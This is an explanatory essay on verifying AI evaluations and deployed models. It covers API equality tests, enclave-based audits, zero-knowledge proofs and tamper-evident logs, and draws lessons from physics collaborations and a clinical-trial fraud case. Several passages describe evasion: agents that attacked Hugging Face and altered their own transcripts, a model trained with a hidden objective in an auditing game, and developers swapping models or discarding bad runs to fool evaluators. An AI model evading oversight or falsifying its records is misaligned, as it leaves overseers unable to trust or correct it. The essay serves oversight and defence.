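Customers cannot hash a model they can reach only through an interface, but they can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test in which both receive the same prompts, typically 25 prompts with ten answers to each. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even an honest provider's answers will differ from the reference answers. The test therefore measures whether answers from the two sources differ more from each other than answers from a single source do.

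For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same piece of text, and then calculates

D = (average matches within the reference sample) + (average matches within the provider's sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

Suppose that two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two provider answers also match at 12, and a reference answer and a provider answer match at 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the same model had produced both samples, the average between samples would also be about 12 and D would be close to zero. To check whether a D of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

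In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but the rate fell to about 75% when both models were Llamas. It often missed mild rounding of the weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity endpoint failed and every Together endpoint passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. The code and a million sample answers are public, so readers can check the method.

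A dishonest provider might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for legitimate differences in how providers run a model, then count the answers that are still too unlikely to have come from the claimed model. Their test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints. With a few hundred requests, it detected when 10% of the answers had been substituted. This cost a few cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses stored answers as a fingerprint. With 250 requests per audit, it distinguished honest service from complete substitution for all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including pairs from the same family.

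A safety evaluator could record such a fingerprint during early access, then send the same prompts to the public product after launch. A mismatch would justify asking the developer for an explanation, although a new filter or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) could also cause one. A match would be weaker evidence than a mismatch. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, because it covers only the answers sampled. A developer that recognised the evaluator's account could serve the tested model to that account and a different model to everyone else. Two checkpoints might also write similarly on ordinary subjects but behave differently on a dangerous one.

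### A private test on a sealed processor

Secure hardware can tie a result to a particular file. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area that a processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what is inside. When a program starts in the enclave, the processor hashes the software and signs the digest with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called hardware attestation. An outsider can learn which program is running by comparing the signed digest with that of a program whose source code is public.

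The developer supplies a private model and the evaluator supplies a private test. The enclave runs the model on the test and releases only a signed score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and had to compress it to fit. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while an uncompressed copy on a GPU answered 58.9%. The gap was partly due to the compression, so anyone who took the signed score as the original model's score would have underestimated that model.

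The test was also slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and ran at less than a hundredth of its speed. Schnabl and colleagues report the cost ratio as 21.7, but that compares the ordinary processors with the GPU.

GPUs with built-in enclaves have removed most of this slowdown. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), puts it at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for one with 70 billion. The largest models remained a problem for longer because they have to run on several chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still reported that GPU enclaves could not spread a job over more than one chip. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA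 Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a newer generation of GPUs that also encrypts the links between them.

Both parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by observing side effects of a computation or by causing the processor to misidentify where data sits in memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several vendors, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But this puts the model and the questions on every machine, and a flaw in any one of them could leak either. Attestation also identifies a program but doesn't show that it is correct, so someone has to read the code.

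### One test from start to finish

This invented example mostly follows the procedure of Schnabl and colleagues. A developer claims that a model is poor at breaking into computer networks, and an evaluator has 400 private questions on the subject.

1. The developer publishes the digest of its checkpoint in a public log. The evaluator publishes the digests of its questions and scoring code, after a regulator has read both and agreed that they are suitable.
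2. An enclave starts a program whose source code is public and creates a fresh pair of keys, one for locking files and one for unlocking them. The processor signs the program's digest together with the locking key. Both parties check the signature and compare the digest with the one they calculated from the source code.
3. The developer encrypts the checkpoint with the locking key, and the evaluator does the same with its questions and code. The unlocking key never leaves the enclave, so neither party can read the other's files.
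4. The enclave decrypts and hashes the files, then runs the evaluator's code in a closed-off area. The model gets 12 questions right. The enclave releases only this total, which could have been any of 401 numbers. A single score therefore carries less than nine bits of information, far too little to smuggle out the weights.
5. The processor signs a record of the program's digest, the digests of the checkpoint, questions and code, and the score of 3%. The parties add the record to the public log.
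6. A reader checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the digests in the record with those published in step 1. If the developer had changed even one weight after committing, the digests would not match.

The reader now has good evidence that this file got this score on this test. Readers usually want to know more, and the table shows what each further claim depends on.

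| Claim | What the reader relies on |
|---|---|
| The committed checkpoint scored 3% on the committed questions | The signature and digests, and therefore the chip's manufacturer |
| The program ran the test properly | Whoever has read the source code |
| The questions measure the ability to break into networks | The evaluator and the regulator |
| The questions were not in the training data | The developer, and the evaluator's care in keeping them secret |
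| The model did its best | The developer and the evaluator |
| Nobody discarded a worse run | The developer and the evaluator, unless the log records every run |
| Customers get this checkpoint | The developer, unless the product also runs in an enclave |
| The developer has no more dangerous model | The developer |

If the evaluator writes its questions after the developer has committed to the checkpoint, the developer cannot have trained that checkpoint on them. But a digest of the questions shows only that they existed by a certain date. The evaluator might have written them a year earlier, so the reader has to take the evaluator's word for when it wrote them.

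Discarded runs are a more serious gap, because the parties could repeat the test and report only the lowest score. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each question on each try, the lowest score from ten runs would be about 3.3% on average, and the processor's signature on it would be genuine. The evaluator would know about all ten runs, because it has to send its questions to each new enclave, but the reader would not. The program could close this gap by recording each run in the public log before showing anyone the score.

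Enclaves could also show that a product runs the checkpoint that was tested. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a second enclave serves the public, loads only a model whose digest matches the tested checkpoint's, and signs each reply along with the audit score. Parts of this are already available commercially. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure runs language models in enclaves under a public policy that lists the approved models, supporting software and system prompts. The policy needs to list system prompts because the same weights can behave differently under other instructions.

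### Pilots with GPT-2 and Gemini

Staff at Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried such a procedure in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with data its owners don't want to share. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that a researcher first wrote the test code using fake versions of the model and data. Each side then reviewed and signed the code, and an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU ran it on the actual model and data.

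The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. Participants asked for something like a web browser's padlock icon, so they would not have to interpret the technical checks themselves. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which a developer of a secret model would not accept. Trask and colleagues expected larger systems to leak information in new ways, for example through the timing of messages between GPUs.

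In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Brundage's auditing institute AVERI tested it on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it on its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

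The pilot was a considerable advance on a test with GPT-2 and five rows of data, because both sides had something to protect. But the enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on them to keep out Google, which owned the machines. The pilot also provided no information about other Gemini models, which auditors at the highest assurance levels would have to examine.

NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that use this software, and plans to draw on the results for voluntary standards. Standard forms for approving code and reporting attestations would save evaluators more of those 28 minutes than a faster chip would.

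### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in a chip maker. The developer publishes the digest of its weights, runs the model, and computes a proof that weights with this digest produce this output from this input. A reader can check the proof without learning the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from single outputs to whole evaluations. Its method converts each model into a long list of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct, proves each answer separately, and bundles the proofs. A further proof lets the developer publish only the accuracy and keep the individual answers private.

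For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, making a proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), while checking it took less than three seconds. Each token the model wrote required a new proof. The file needed to construct the proofs took up 219 gigabytes.

Later systems are far faster, though their published costs are easy to misread. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days. *Sable* (2026) gives the cost of the same system as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. That works out at about 785 seconds for all 2,000 tokens:

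30.2 × 10⁻¹² × 13 × 10⁹ × 2,000 ≈ 785

The two figures seem to describe the same measurement. A single pass can process a long text, so once an answer is complete, the developer can prove all its tokens together. On that basis, proving the answer would take about 13 minutes instead of 18 days.

*Sable* reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on a model with 32 billion parameters, a figure that is low partly because it ran on a more powerful GPU. At that rate, proving 400 answers of 2,000 tokens would take roughly three and a half to five and a half hours. Sable does not yet hide the weights, so its proofs are not zero-knowledge. The paper compares Sable with FlashProve, which does hide them and proves a much larger model in a similar time per parameter in use, with texts of 1,024 tokens.

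A developer can save more time by proving only part of the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the developer commit to every intermediate number in a calculation, then reveal a few for checking. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a full proof. The checker receives about 3.4 megabytes, including some of the weights, and could miss an error in the parts of the calculation that were not revealed.

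South and colleagues propose another saving, in which the developer answers at once and proves an answer only when somebody challenges it. A challenge almost always exposes a false answer, so the chance of catching any one false answer is nearly equal to the share of answers that people challenge. The method works only if the developer keeps the records needed for a proof and somebody pays for the challenges.

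Even a complete proof covers only the calculation, and South and colleagues concede that it is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Agent tests are harder to prove because the score also depends on tools, a simulated network and often a model judge. South and colleagues could prove which program a model had written, but proving privately that the program worked would have required proving its execution too. An enclave can run the tools and the judge alongside the model, so it is currently more practical for most dangerous-capability tests. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) also describes enclaves as the computationally efficient alternative.

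### Logs that show changes

Enclaves and proofs certify particular calculations, but an investigator may need to know what an agent did over several weeks. A tamper-evident log makes it hard to change that record without detection. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which each entry contains a number, the event details, the previous entry's digest, and a digest of all of these. If someone edits entry 57, its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 58. Anyone can find the break by recalculating the digests from the beginning.

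A person with full control of the log could edit entry 57 and then recalculate every later digest, leaving no break in the chain. An outsider can detect this only if they already hold a copy of the latest digest from before the edit, which would no longer match. Each entry's digest can cover a digest of the sensitive details instead of the details themselves, so the operator can still erase a customer's data on request without breaking the chain.

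The technique began as a way to time-stamp documents, and the web now uses it on a very large scale to record the certificates that identify websites. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies it to AI agents, describes a remaining attack called a split view, in which a dishonest operator shows different but internally consistent logs to different readers. The remedy is to have several independent witnesses sign each new version of the log before anyone accepts it. Each witness handles only a short digest, so signing takes little work and reveals nothing about the contents.

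These checks cannot detect an event that the log never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. Checking the chain of digests revealed none of them, because the false record had not been changed after it was written. A separate log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The agents that altered their transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face might have defeated a tamper-evident log if they had falsified entries before the log sealed them.

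For this reason, a log can support an accusation more easily than a denial. One authentic entry can show that an agent attacked a real company. To show that no agent did, an investigator needs records from every route an attack could have taken, such as the network equipment and the package store, and those records must be kept independently of the agent's software. A developer and a contractor could start by sending each other the latest digest of their logs every hour during a test. If either later changed the logs covered by a digest, the other could prove it, though either could still fail to record an event at all.

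## How physics collaborations check their members' work

A signed log or a cryptographic proof can verify a file or a calculation, but an evaluation also depends on much human work that these tools don't cover. Physicists have relied on colleagues' unchecked work for decades. Since Hardwig wrote about a paper with 99 authors, the largest physics collaborations have grown to thousands of members.

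ATLAS and CMS are the two largest detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2012, each had a collaboration of about 3,000 scientists. Some built and calibrated one layer of a detector. Others wrote the trigger, a system that selects almost instantly which collisions to record. Each second it kept a few hundred out of many millions and discarded the rest, which no one could examine later. Others maintained the software that turns electrical signals into particle tracks. A much smaller team then used all of this work to make a single measurement.

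Before a collaboration releases a result, members who did not work on the analysis question it, and the whole collaboration can comment on the draft paper. The paper then lists every member as an author, usually in alphabetical order. A joint ATLAS and CMS paper from 2015 had 5,154 authors, few of whom could have checked more than a small part of it.

### Two detectors and one particle

CERN has two large detectors, ATLAS and CMS, partly so that physicists can check the results from one against the other. The detectors have different magnets and sensors, and separate teams analyse their data. On 4 July 2012, both teams announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson. In the papers that followed, the ATLAS team put its mass at 126.0 gigaelectronvolts (a unit of mass for particles) and the CMS team at 125.3, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6. Each team's signal was at least five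 standard deviations above the expected background. If no such particle existed, background noise would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million experiments.

The second detector was also useful when ATLAS's two measurements of the Higgs boson's mass seemed to conflict. By 2015, ATLAS had measured 126.0 GeV from decays into two photons but 124.5 GeV from decays into four electrons or muons. Someone who had only these figures might have suspected a faulty calibration, or even two particles. CMS's figures differed in the opposite direction, with 124.7 GeV from photons and 125.6 GeV from the other decays, which made chance a more likely explanation. The combined result from both experiments was 125.09 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.24 GeV.

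Two detectors can also show the same false signal. In December 2015, both collaborations reported an unexpected excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. Neither excess was close to five standard deviations. By August 2016, the collaborations had several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared.

The closest equivalent in AI would be two evaluators that test the same checkpoint with their own tasks and code, and see each other's results only after both have finished. The national institutes have done part of this with open-weight models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI saw each other's results before publishing. With a secret model, the developer would have to give both evaluators good access in the same few weeks before launch. Evaluators also have less time than physicists, who could spend years building a second detector because the particle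 would still be there, since a model may have a successor before the slower evaluator finishes. The evaluators could at least publish hash commitments to their results before comparing them, which would take minutes.

### Choosing the method before seeing the answer

Physicists make hundreds of small choices in an analysis, such as which events are too noisy to keep. If they can see how each choice affects the result, they may unknowingly settle on the ones that give the answer they hope for. Suppose ten versions of an analysis are defensible and each has a 5% chance of showing a false signal. If the versions were independent, a team that tried all ten would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false signal.

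In a blind analysis, the team fixes its choices before it can see the result. CMS did this in 2012, when its members already knew that the previous year's data had hinted at something near 125 GeV. The collaboration formally approved its methods for selecting events while the region where a signal might appear was still hidden, and looked at that region only in June, a few weeks before the announcement. A team can also tune its methods on data that it will not search for signals. Physicists searching for gravitational waves in 2009 and 2010 set aside about 10% of their data for this purpose and for checking data quality.

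AI evaluators could copy this more easily than any of the other checks, because it requires no secrets from the developer. Before the model arrives, they could write down the number of attempts, the model judge's instructions and the score that would count as dangerous. But a new model may need a different set-up, and an evaluator that freezes its prompts too early may record a failure that better tool instructions would have prevented. It could instead spend its first days improving the set-up on a tenth of the tasks, then freeze everything and run the rest once. An evaluator with only four or five days of access may be tempted to skip those improvements, and will then probably underestimate the model.

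### A false signal in a sealed envelope

Blind analysis guards against wishful choices, but it does not test whether a collaboration would recognise a real discovery. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, looks for gravitational waves, ripples in space that slightly change the distance between mirrors several kilometres apart. Before LIGO had detected one, it and its European partner Virgo tested themselves with blind injections. According to the slides *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, three or four people secretly moved the mirrors to imitate a wave and recorded what they had done in an "envelope". They could also inject nothing and leave the envelope empty. The detectors' own records would have revealed an injection, so the analysts promised not to look at the relevant channels among about 200,000.

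On 16 September 2010, the detectors registered a strong fake signal that seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. The scientists, who did not yet know it was fake, called it the Big Dog. According to LIGO's own account, they alerted telescopes to look for an afterglow, searched for faults in the instruments and calculated that noise would produce such a signal only about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. They learned that the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when they opened the envelope with 300 people in the room and another 100 on a video link.

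The analysts had found the signal but thought it came from two black holes, whereas the envelope described a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, they traced the discrepancy to the people who had planted the signal. Their old software had an outdated model of the wave and a sign error for one detector. According to seminar slides from ICRR (2011), a Japanese cosmic-ray research institute, a more general search for bursts of any shape would not have been enough to claim a detection on its own. It estimated that noise would produce such an event once every 3.3 years, short of its eight-year threshold.

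An earlier drill exposed a different weakness. The planted signal arrived while the ground near one observatory was shaking, and a data-quality rule removed that period from the main list of candidates. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the analysts had planned to search the rejected data for strong signals. Someone revealed the details of the drill before they did, so nobody knows whether they would have found the planted one.

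At least one planted signal seems never to have been entered in the records. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) ran modern software on LIGO's old data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce such an event less than once in a billion years. Neither the public lists nor LIGO's internal records mentioned a planted signal at that time. But data from a channel that controlled one of the mirrors showed that somebody had imitated a merger at exactly that moment. That channel is not public, so an outsider with the same software could have announced a discovery and had no way to find the mistake.

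The drills took a lot of time and effort, and the review article *Gravitational Waves* (2012) calls the Big Dog exercise extreme in both. A participant wrote in Nautilus that the team "teetered between exhilaration and exhaustion" because the signal might be a joke. But the uncertainty was also useful because, as a talk by LIGO (2017) points out, it gave scientists who longed for a discovery a reason to doubt the signal and those who assumed it was a drill a reason to take it seriously.

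LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, and its members then had to check whether one of them had faked it. In a set of slides, the physicist Matthew Evans (2015) ruled out an ordinary injection because nobody had yet worked out how to make one with the upgraded detectors. He also considered what a rogue insider might do, such as replacing the stored data or adding hidden hardware. The drills had relied on an honour code, which could not show whether a member had faked the signal.

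### Planting flaws for AI auditors

AI researchers have tried something similar. In March 2025, Anthropic published the results of an auditing game in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, did not. Most outside evaluators have access more like the fourth team's.

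An organiser who plants enough flaws can also estimate how many real ones the auditors missed. Suppose an organiser plants 20 false entries in a developer's records, and the auditors find 14 of them along with 7 genuine problems. They found 70% of the planted entries, so if the genuine problems were equally hard to find, there were probably about 10 (7 ÷ 0.7), of which the auditors missed three. This estimate is rough, because finding 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would mean one to eight missed problems. One success out of one, as with the Big Dog, is compatible with a rate as low as 5%. LIGO measured its sensitivity separately, using large numbers of simulated signals that it did not hide from its members, and used the blind drill to test how those members would behave.

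The estimate also depends on the planted flaws resembling real ones. Only the developer can train a flaw into its own secret model, so it would be choosing the test for its own auditors, and it has every reason to choose a flaw they will find. A government institute could reduce this problem by choosing the flaw at random from a long list and holding the sealed record of the choice, but the developer's staff would still have to do the training and keep the flawed version away from customers. The Big Dog exercise also took 179 days from the signal to the opening of the envelope, and an AI developer might be selling a different model by then.

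Planting flaws in records is quicker and cheaper. With the developer's permission, an institute could insert a bad test result into the internal logs or a false answer into the written assurances, and see whether the evaluator notices. The same method could test a developer's own monitoring. OpenAI took a week to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and a secret drill might have revealed that weakness earlier. Someone outside the company should keep a full list of the drills. Otherwise a forgotten drill could turn up years later as an apparent incident, like the signal of June 2007, or a company could dismiss a real incident as a drill.

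### Neutrinos that arrived too early

CERN sent neutrinos, particles that pass through matter almost undisturbed, through 730 km of rock to the OPERA experiment, in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. On 23 September 2011, OPERA reported that about 15,000 of them appeared to have travelled faster than light, arriving some 60 nanoseconds early. Its members had looked for an error for months and had kept the analysis blind by using outdated timing values until the end. The collaboration asked for outside scrutiny and independent measurements, according to *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, a page that CERN updated as the story developed.

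In the autumn, CERN sent much shorter pulses so that OPERA could match each neutrino to its pulse. About 20 neutrinos gave the same result as before, which ruled out a mistake in the statistical analysis. But this first repeat was misleading because OPERA was still using the same clock and cables, and any fault in them would have affected both measurements equally.

In December, OPERA's members began rechecking the fibre that carried the time signal 8.3 km from the surface to the underground detector. The signal took 73 nanoseconds longer than it had in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012, they had found the cause, a badly connected optical cable. They also found that the detector's main clock ran slightly fast, which had partly hidden the cable's effect. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), which the collaboration later corrected,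 reports that outside specialists had checked part of the timing system. A Swiss metrology institute calibrated the satellite link between the two laboratories in 2008, and a German one verified it in 2011. The fault was between that link and the detector, where OPERA relied on its own earlier measurement, which was correct at the time.

A neighbouring detector, LVD, helped to date the fault. Some cosmic-ray particles passed through OPERA and then through LVD, about 160 metres away. Physicists compared the arrival times and found that OPERA's had shifted abruptly around August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011. The bad connection had therefore affected all the data behind the claim. In March 2012, a third experiment, ICARUS, reported that it had timed seven neutrinos from the autumn beam with its own equipment, and all were consistent with the speed of light. This small sample was better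 evidence than OPERA's 15,000 neutrinos because its timing did not depend on the faulty connection. By 8 June, four experiments at Gran Sasso agreed that the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light. OPERA's own corrected result had them arriving 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would, well within its margin of error.

Outsiders gave OPERA a strong reason to keep looking and supplied independent measurements, though they did not find the loose cable themselves. AI evaluators seldom get this kind of help. A developer may withdraw the tested version or restore its filters, leaving outsiders nothing to repeat the test on. Rival AI developers do not usually share their unreleased models the way rival laboratories shared a beam at Gran Sasso. OPERA's result also attracted scrutiny because it was so hard to believe. The cable had been loose for three years before anyone noticed, and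 people might never have checked it if the fault had made the neutrinos look normal. Nearly everyone hopes for a finding of "no dangerous capability", so an error that produces one may also get little scrutiny.

### Who answers for the whole result?

The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argued in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014) that in some large projects nobody can answer for the result. They call research radically collaborative when its parts require such different expertise that no member can assess them all. Each group has to make judgement calls that involve values as well as facts. For example, a group that is worried about false alarms will set a stricter threshold than one that is worried about missing something. These choices are then hidden in the data and software that the next group uses. The final result reflects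 many attitudes to risk that nobody has coordinated, and no author can defend the balance between them.

In LIGO's earlier drill, one group wrote a data-quality rule to exclude periods of unreliable data, and another searched for signals. Both aims were reasonable, but together the groups produced a list that left out a strong signal, and neither had decided that this omission was acceptable.

A collaboration can arguably be accountable even if no single member understands everything. Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that large-scale science strained the idea of attribution, but that each contributor can still explain their own part and face consequences for misconduct. OPERA, for example, traced its error to one cable. In March 2012, after months of internal tension, spokesperson Antonio Ereditato and physics coordinator Dario Autiero lost votes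 of no confidence over the affair and resigned, according to Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*.

This reply is only partly convincing. OPERA's members could explain the fault after they had found it, but Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla ask who can vouch for the result beforehand. Physics World reports that OPERA's members disagreed about whether the measurement was ready to publish. A majority voted for publication, and each researcher then decided whether to sign. That choice let members express confidence or doubt, but it didn't enable any of them to check the whole timing system. LIGO came closer because a separate committee reviewed the complete argument before the members voted.

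An AI evaluation has fewer participants than a physics collaboration, but they work for different organisations and have no common board to question them or vote on the result. The developer answers for its statements and the evaluator for its tests, but neither may answer for the claim that the tested checkpoint matches the product. The parties could name a person to answer for each claim that connects their work. An AI agent cannot answer for its own work because, as Mo points out, it has no reputation to lose and its explanations may not reflect how it reached a conclusion. A person therefore has to take responsibility for a model judge's verdicts, and needs complete records to do so.

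### Trust that reduces independence

Closer cooperation can make members' checks less reliable, even in a well-run collaboration. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that scientists need shared methods, data and training to judge and trust one another's work. But the more they share, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes, so their agreement becomes weaker evidence even as they grow more confident in it. A successful replication may show only that a second laboratory copied the first one's assumptions. Duede and Evans think open science can add to the problem, because the first good dataset or piece of code to appear often becomes the standard and crowds out alternatives.

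AI evaluators face the same trade-off. Developers are more willing to give access to evaluators whose methods they know, so one that works differently enough to catch an error the others share may find it harder to get access and to persuade people that its findings are sound.

The neutrino case suggests that even partial independence can limit the damage. ICARUS shared a laboratory and a beam with OPERA, and its physicists had much the same training, but it had its own timing system, and OPERA's fault was in the timing. Since nobody knows in advance where a fault will be, evaluators could divide the likely places among themselves, such as the judge, the code and the choice of checkpoint. Each would check its own share and trust the others on everything else.

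## How multi-centre trials and shared medical data handle false reports

ICARUS could check OPERA's result by timing neutrinos from the same beam. But an operation to remove a tumour can't be repeated, and usually nobody outside the hospital sees it, so medical researchers who combine reports from many hospitals have had to find other ways to check them.

A trial that compares two treatments may need thousands of patients, more than one hospital can supply. In a multi-centre trial, each hospital looks for patients who meet written eligibility rules, and a coordinating centre assigns each patient to a treatment at random. The hospital then treats the patient, follows her for years and fills in forms about what happened. The centre's statisticians pool the forms from all the hospitals. The centre knows which treatment it assigned, but it depends on the forms for nearly everything else, including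 whether the patient was eligible, had the assigned operation and is still alive.

According to The Cancer Letter, about 5,000 doctors and nearly 34,000 patients took part in studies run by the Pittsburgh-based National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), and its offices received hundreds of thousands of pieces of paper each year. Its best-known trial, B-06, compared mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, with lumpectomy, which removes the tumour and spares most of the breast.

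### One operation with two dates

In June 1990, a member of NSABP's staff found two copies of the same operation report from St. Luc Hospital in Montreal. One dated the surgery 19 June 1987 and the other 29 June. The patient was eligible for her trial only if the later date was correct, because the earlier one left too much time between her surgery and her random assignment.

NSABP's deputy director, Walter Cronin, at first thought that a French-speaking hospital might keep its records differently. He audited St. Luc in September and found more discrepancies. In December, he reported that the hospital had sent follow-up information on two patients who were already dead, but he still saw no evidence of intentional falsification. In January 1991, he and two colleagues reviewed 120 cases there and found alterations in five. Cronin also picked up two versions of a laboratory report, labelled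 "vrai" (true) and "faux" (false), that differed in one reading.

Roger Poisson, the surgeon who ran St. Luc's part in the trials, admitted the falsifications in February. US government investigators then went through the charts of all 1,504 patients the hospital had entered since 1977. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* (1993) reports that they found 115 fabrications or falsifications, most of which made ineligible patients look eligible. Poisson's staff had made the changes on his instructions. A Montreal cancer specialist told Time (*Breast Cancer*) that Poisson was proud of enrolling most of his patients in trials and getting grants.

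NSABP's routine audits covered eight charts per hospital, however many patients the hospital had entered. The falsifications affected 99 of the 1,504 patients, or 6.6%, so eight charts chosen at random would have had a 42% chance of including at least one affected patient. In the early years, when Poisson altered only a handful of records, the chance was much lower, about 8% if one chart in 100 was false. At the overall rate, the auditors would have needed about 44 charts to have a 95% chance. This number hardly depends on hospital size, so eight charts would have been too few for most small hospitals too.

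### Five years to a corrected paper

NSABP's chairman, Bernard Fisher, reported the case to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), which funded the trials, as soon as Poisson confessed. The federal investigation took nearly two years, which the director of the office in charge blamed on a shortage of staff and a period with no money for travel. The Office of Research Integrity described the case in its newsletter in April 1993, and NIH's *Final Findings of Scientific Misconduct* (1993) listed it in June. Few people noticed until the Chicago Tribune put it on the front page on 13 March 1994.

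Fisher had felt no need to publicise the fraud, because his staff had found that leaving out Poisson's patients did not change the main results. According to The Cancer Letter's *NCI To Require Prompt Publication Of Data Affected By Falsification* (1994), NSABP presented this finding to NCI and the Office of Research Integrity in March 1992. The finding itself went unverified for the next two years. Congressman John Dingell, who was investigating the affair, asked why NCI had waited so long to seek an independent review.

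The corrected paper came out in November 1995, more than five years after the discovery of the two dates. In *Reanalysis and results after 12 years of follow-up*, Fisher, Anderson and colleagues (1995) analysed the trial three times. They first included all 2,105 randomly assigned women, then only the 1,851 who were eligible and met some other conditions, and finally those 1,851 without the 322 from St. Luc. Survival did not differ significantly between mastectomy and lumpectomy in any of the three analyses. Radiation still reduced the risk of the cancer returning in the same breast, from 35% to 10% over 12 years.

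The conclusion about survival held up partly because Poisson falsified records mostly to get women into a trial, before the coordinating centre assigned their treatment. Random assignment then spread the ineligible women across all the treatments, so they had little effect on the comparison. False reports about outcomes could have done much more damage. If 150 of 500 patients die on each of two treatments, and a hospital hides 20 deaths on one of them, that treatment's reported death rate falls from 30% to 26%, and it falsely appears to save lives.

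Removing data is also unlikely to overturn a finding of "no significant difference". With 322 fewer patients, the margins of error grow by about 10%, which makes a real difference harder to detect. A careful reader would therefore check whether the estimated difference changed and how large a difference the remaining data could rule out. Similarly, a finding that a model has no dangerous capability is unlikely to change if an evaluator discards some of the tests.

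The St. Luc case also raised doubts about the other hospitals. In 1994, NCI sent auditors to 37 of them to compare NSABP's data with the original records of 1,554 women. *The National Cancer Institute audit* (1995) reports that the auditors verified 97.5% of 7,770 data points, could not verify 1.6% and found discrepancies in 0.9%. These results were good evidence that the trial's data were adequate, though the University Times reports that investigators found irregularities at 11 other NSABP sites.

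### Checking reports against hospital charts

NCI's auditors were doing source-data verification, which means comparing the data a hospital has reported with the hospital's own records. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this accounts for 25% to 40% of the cost of a trial and 46% of the time monitors spend at hospitals.

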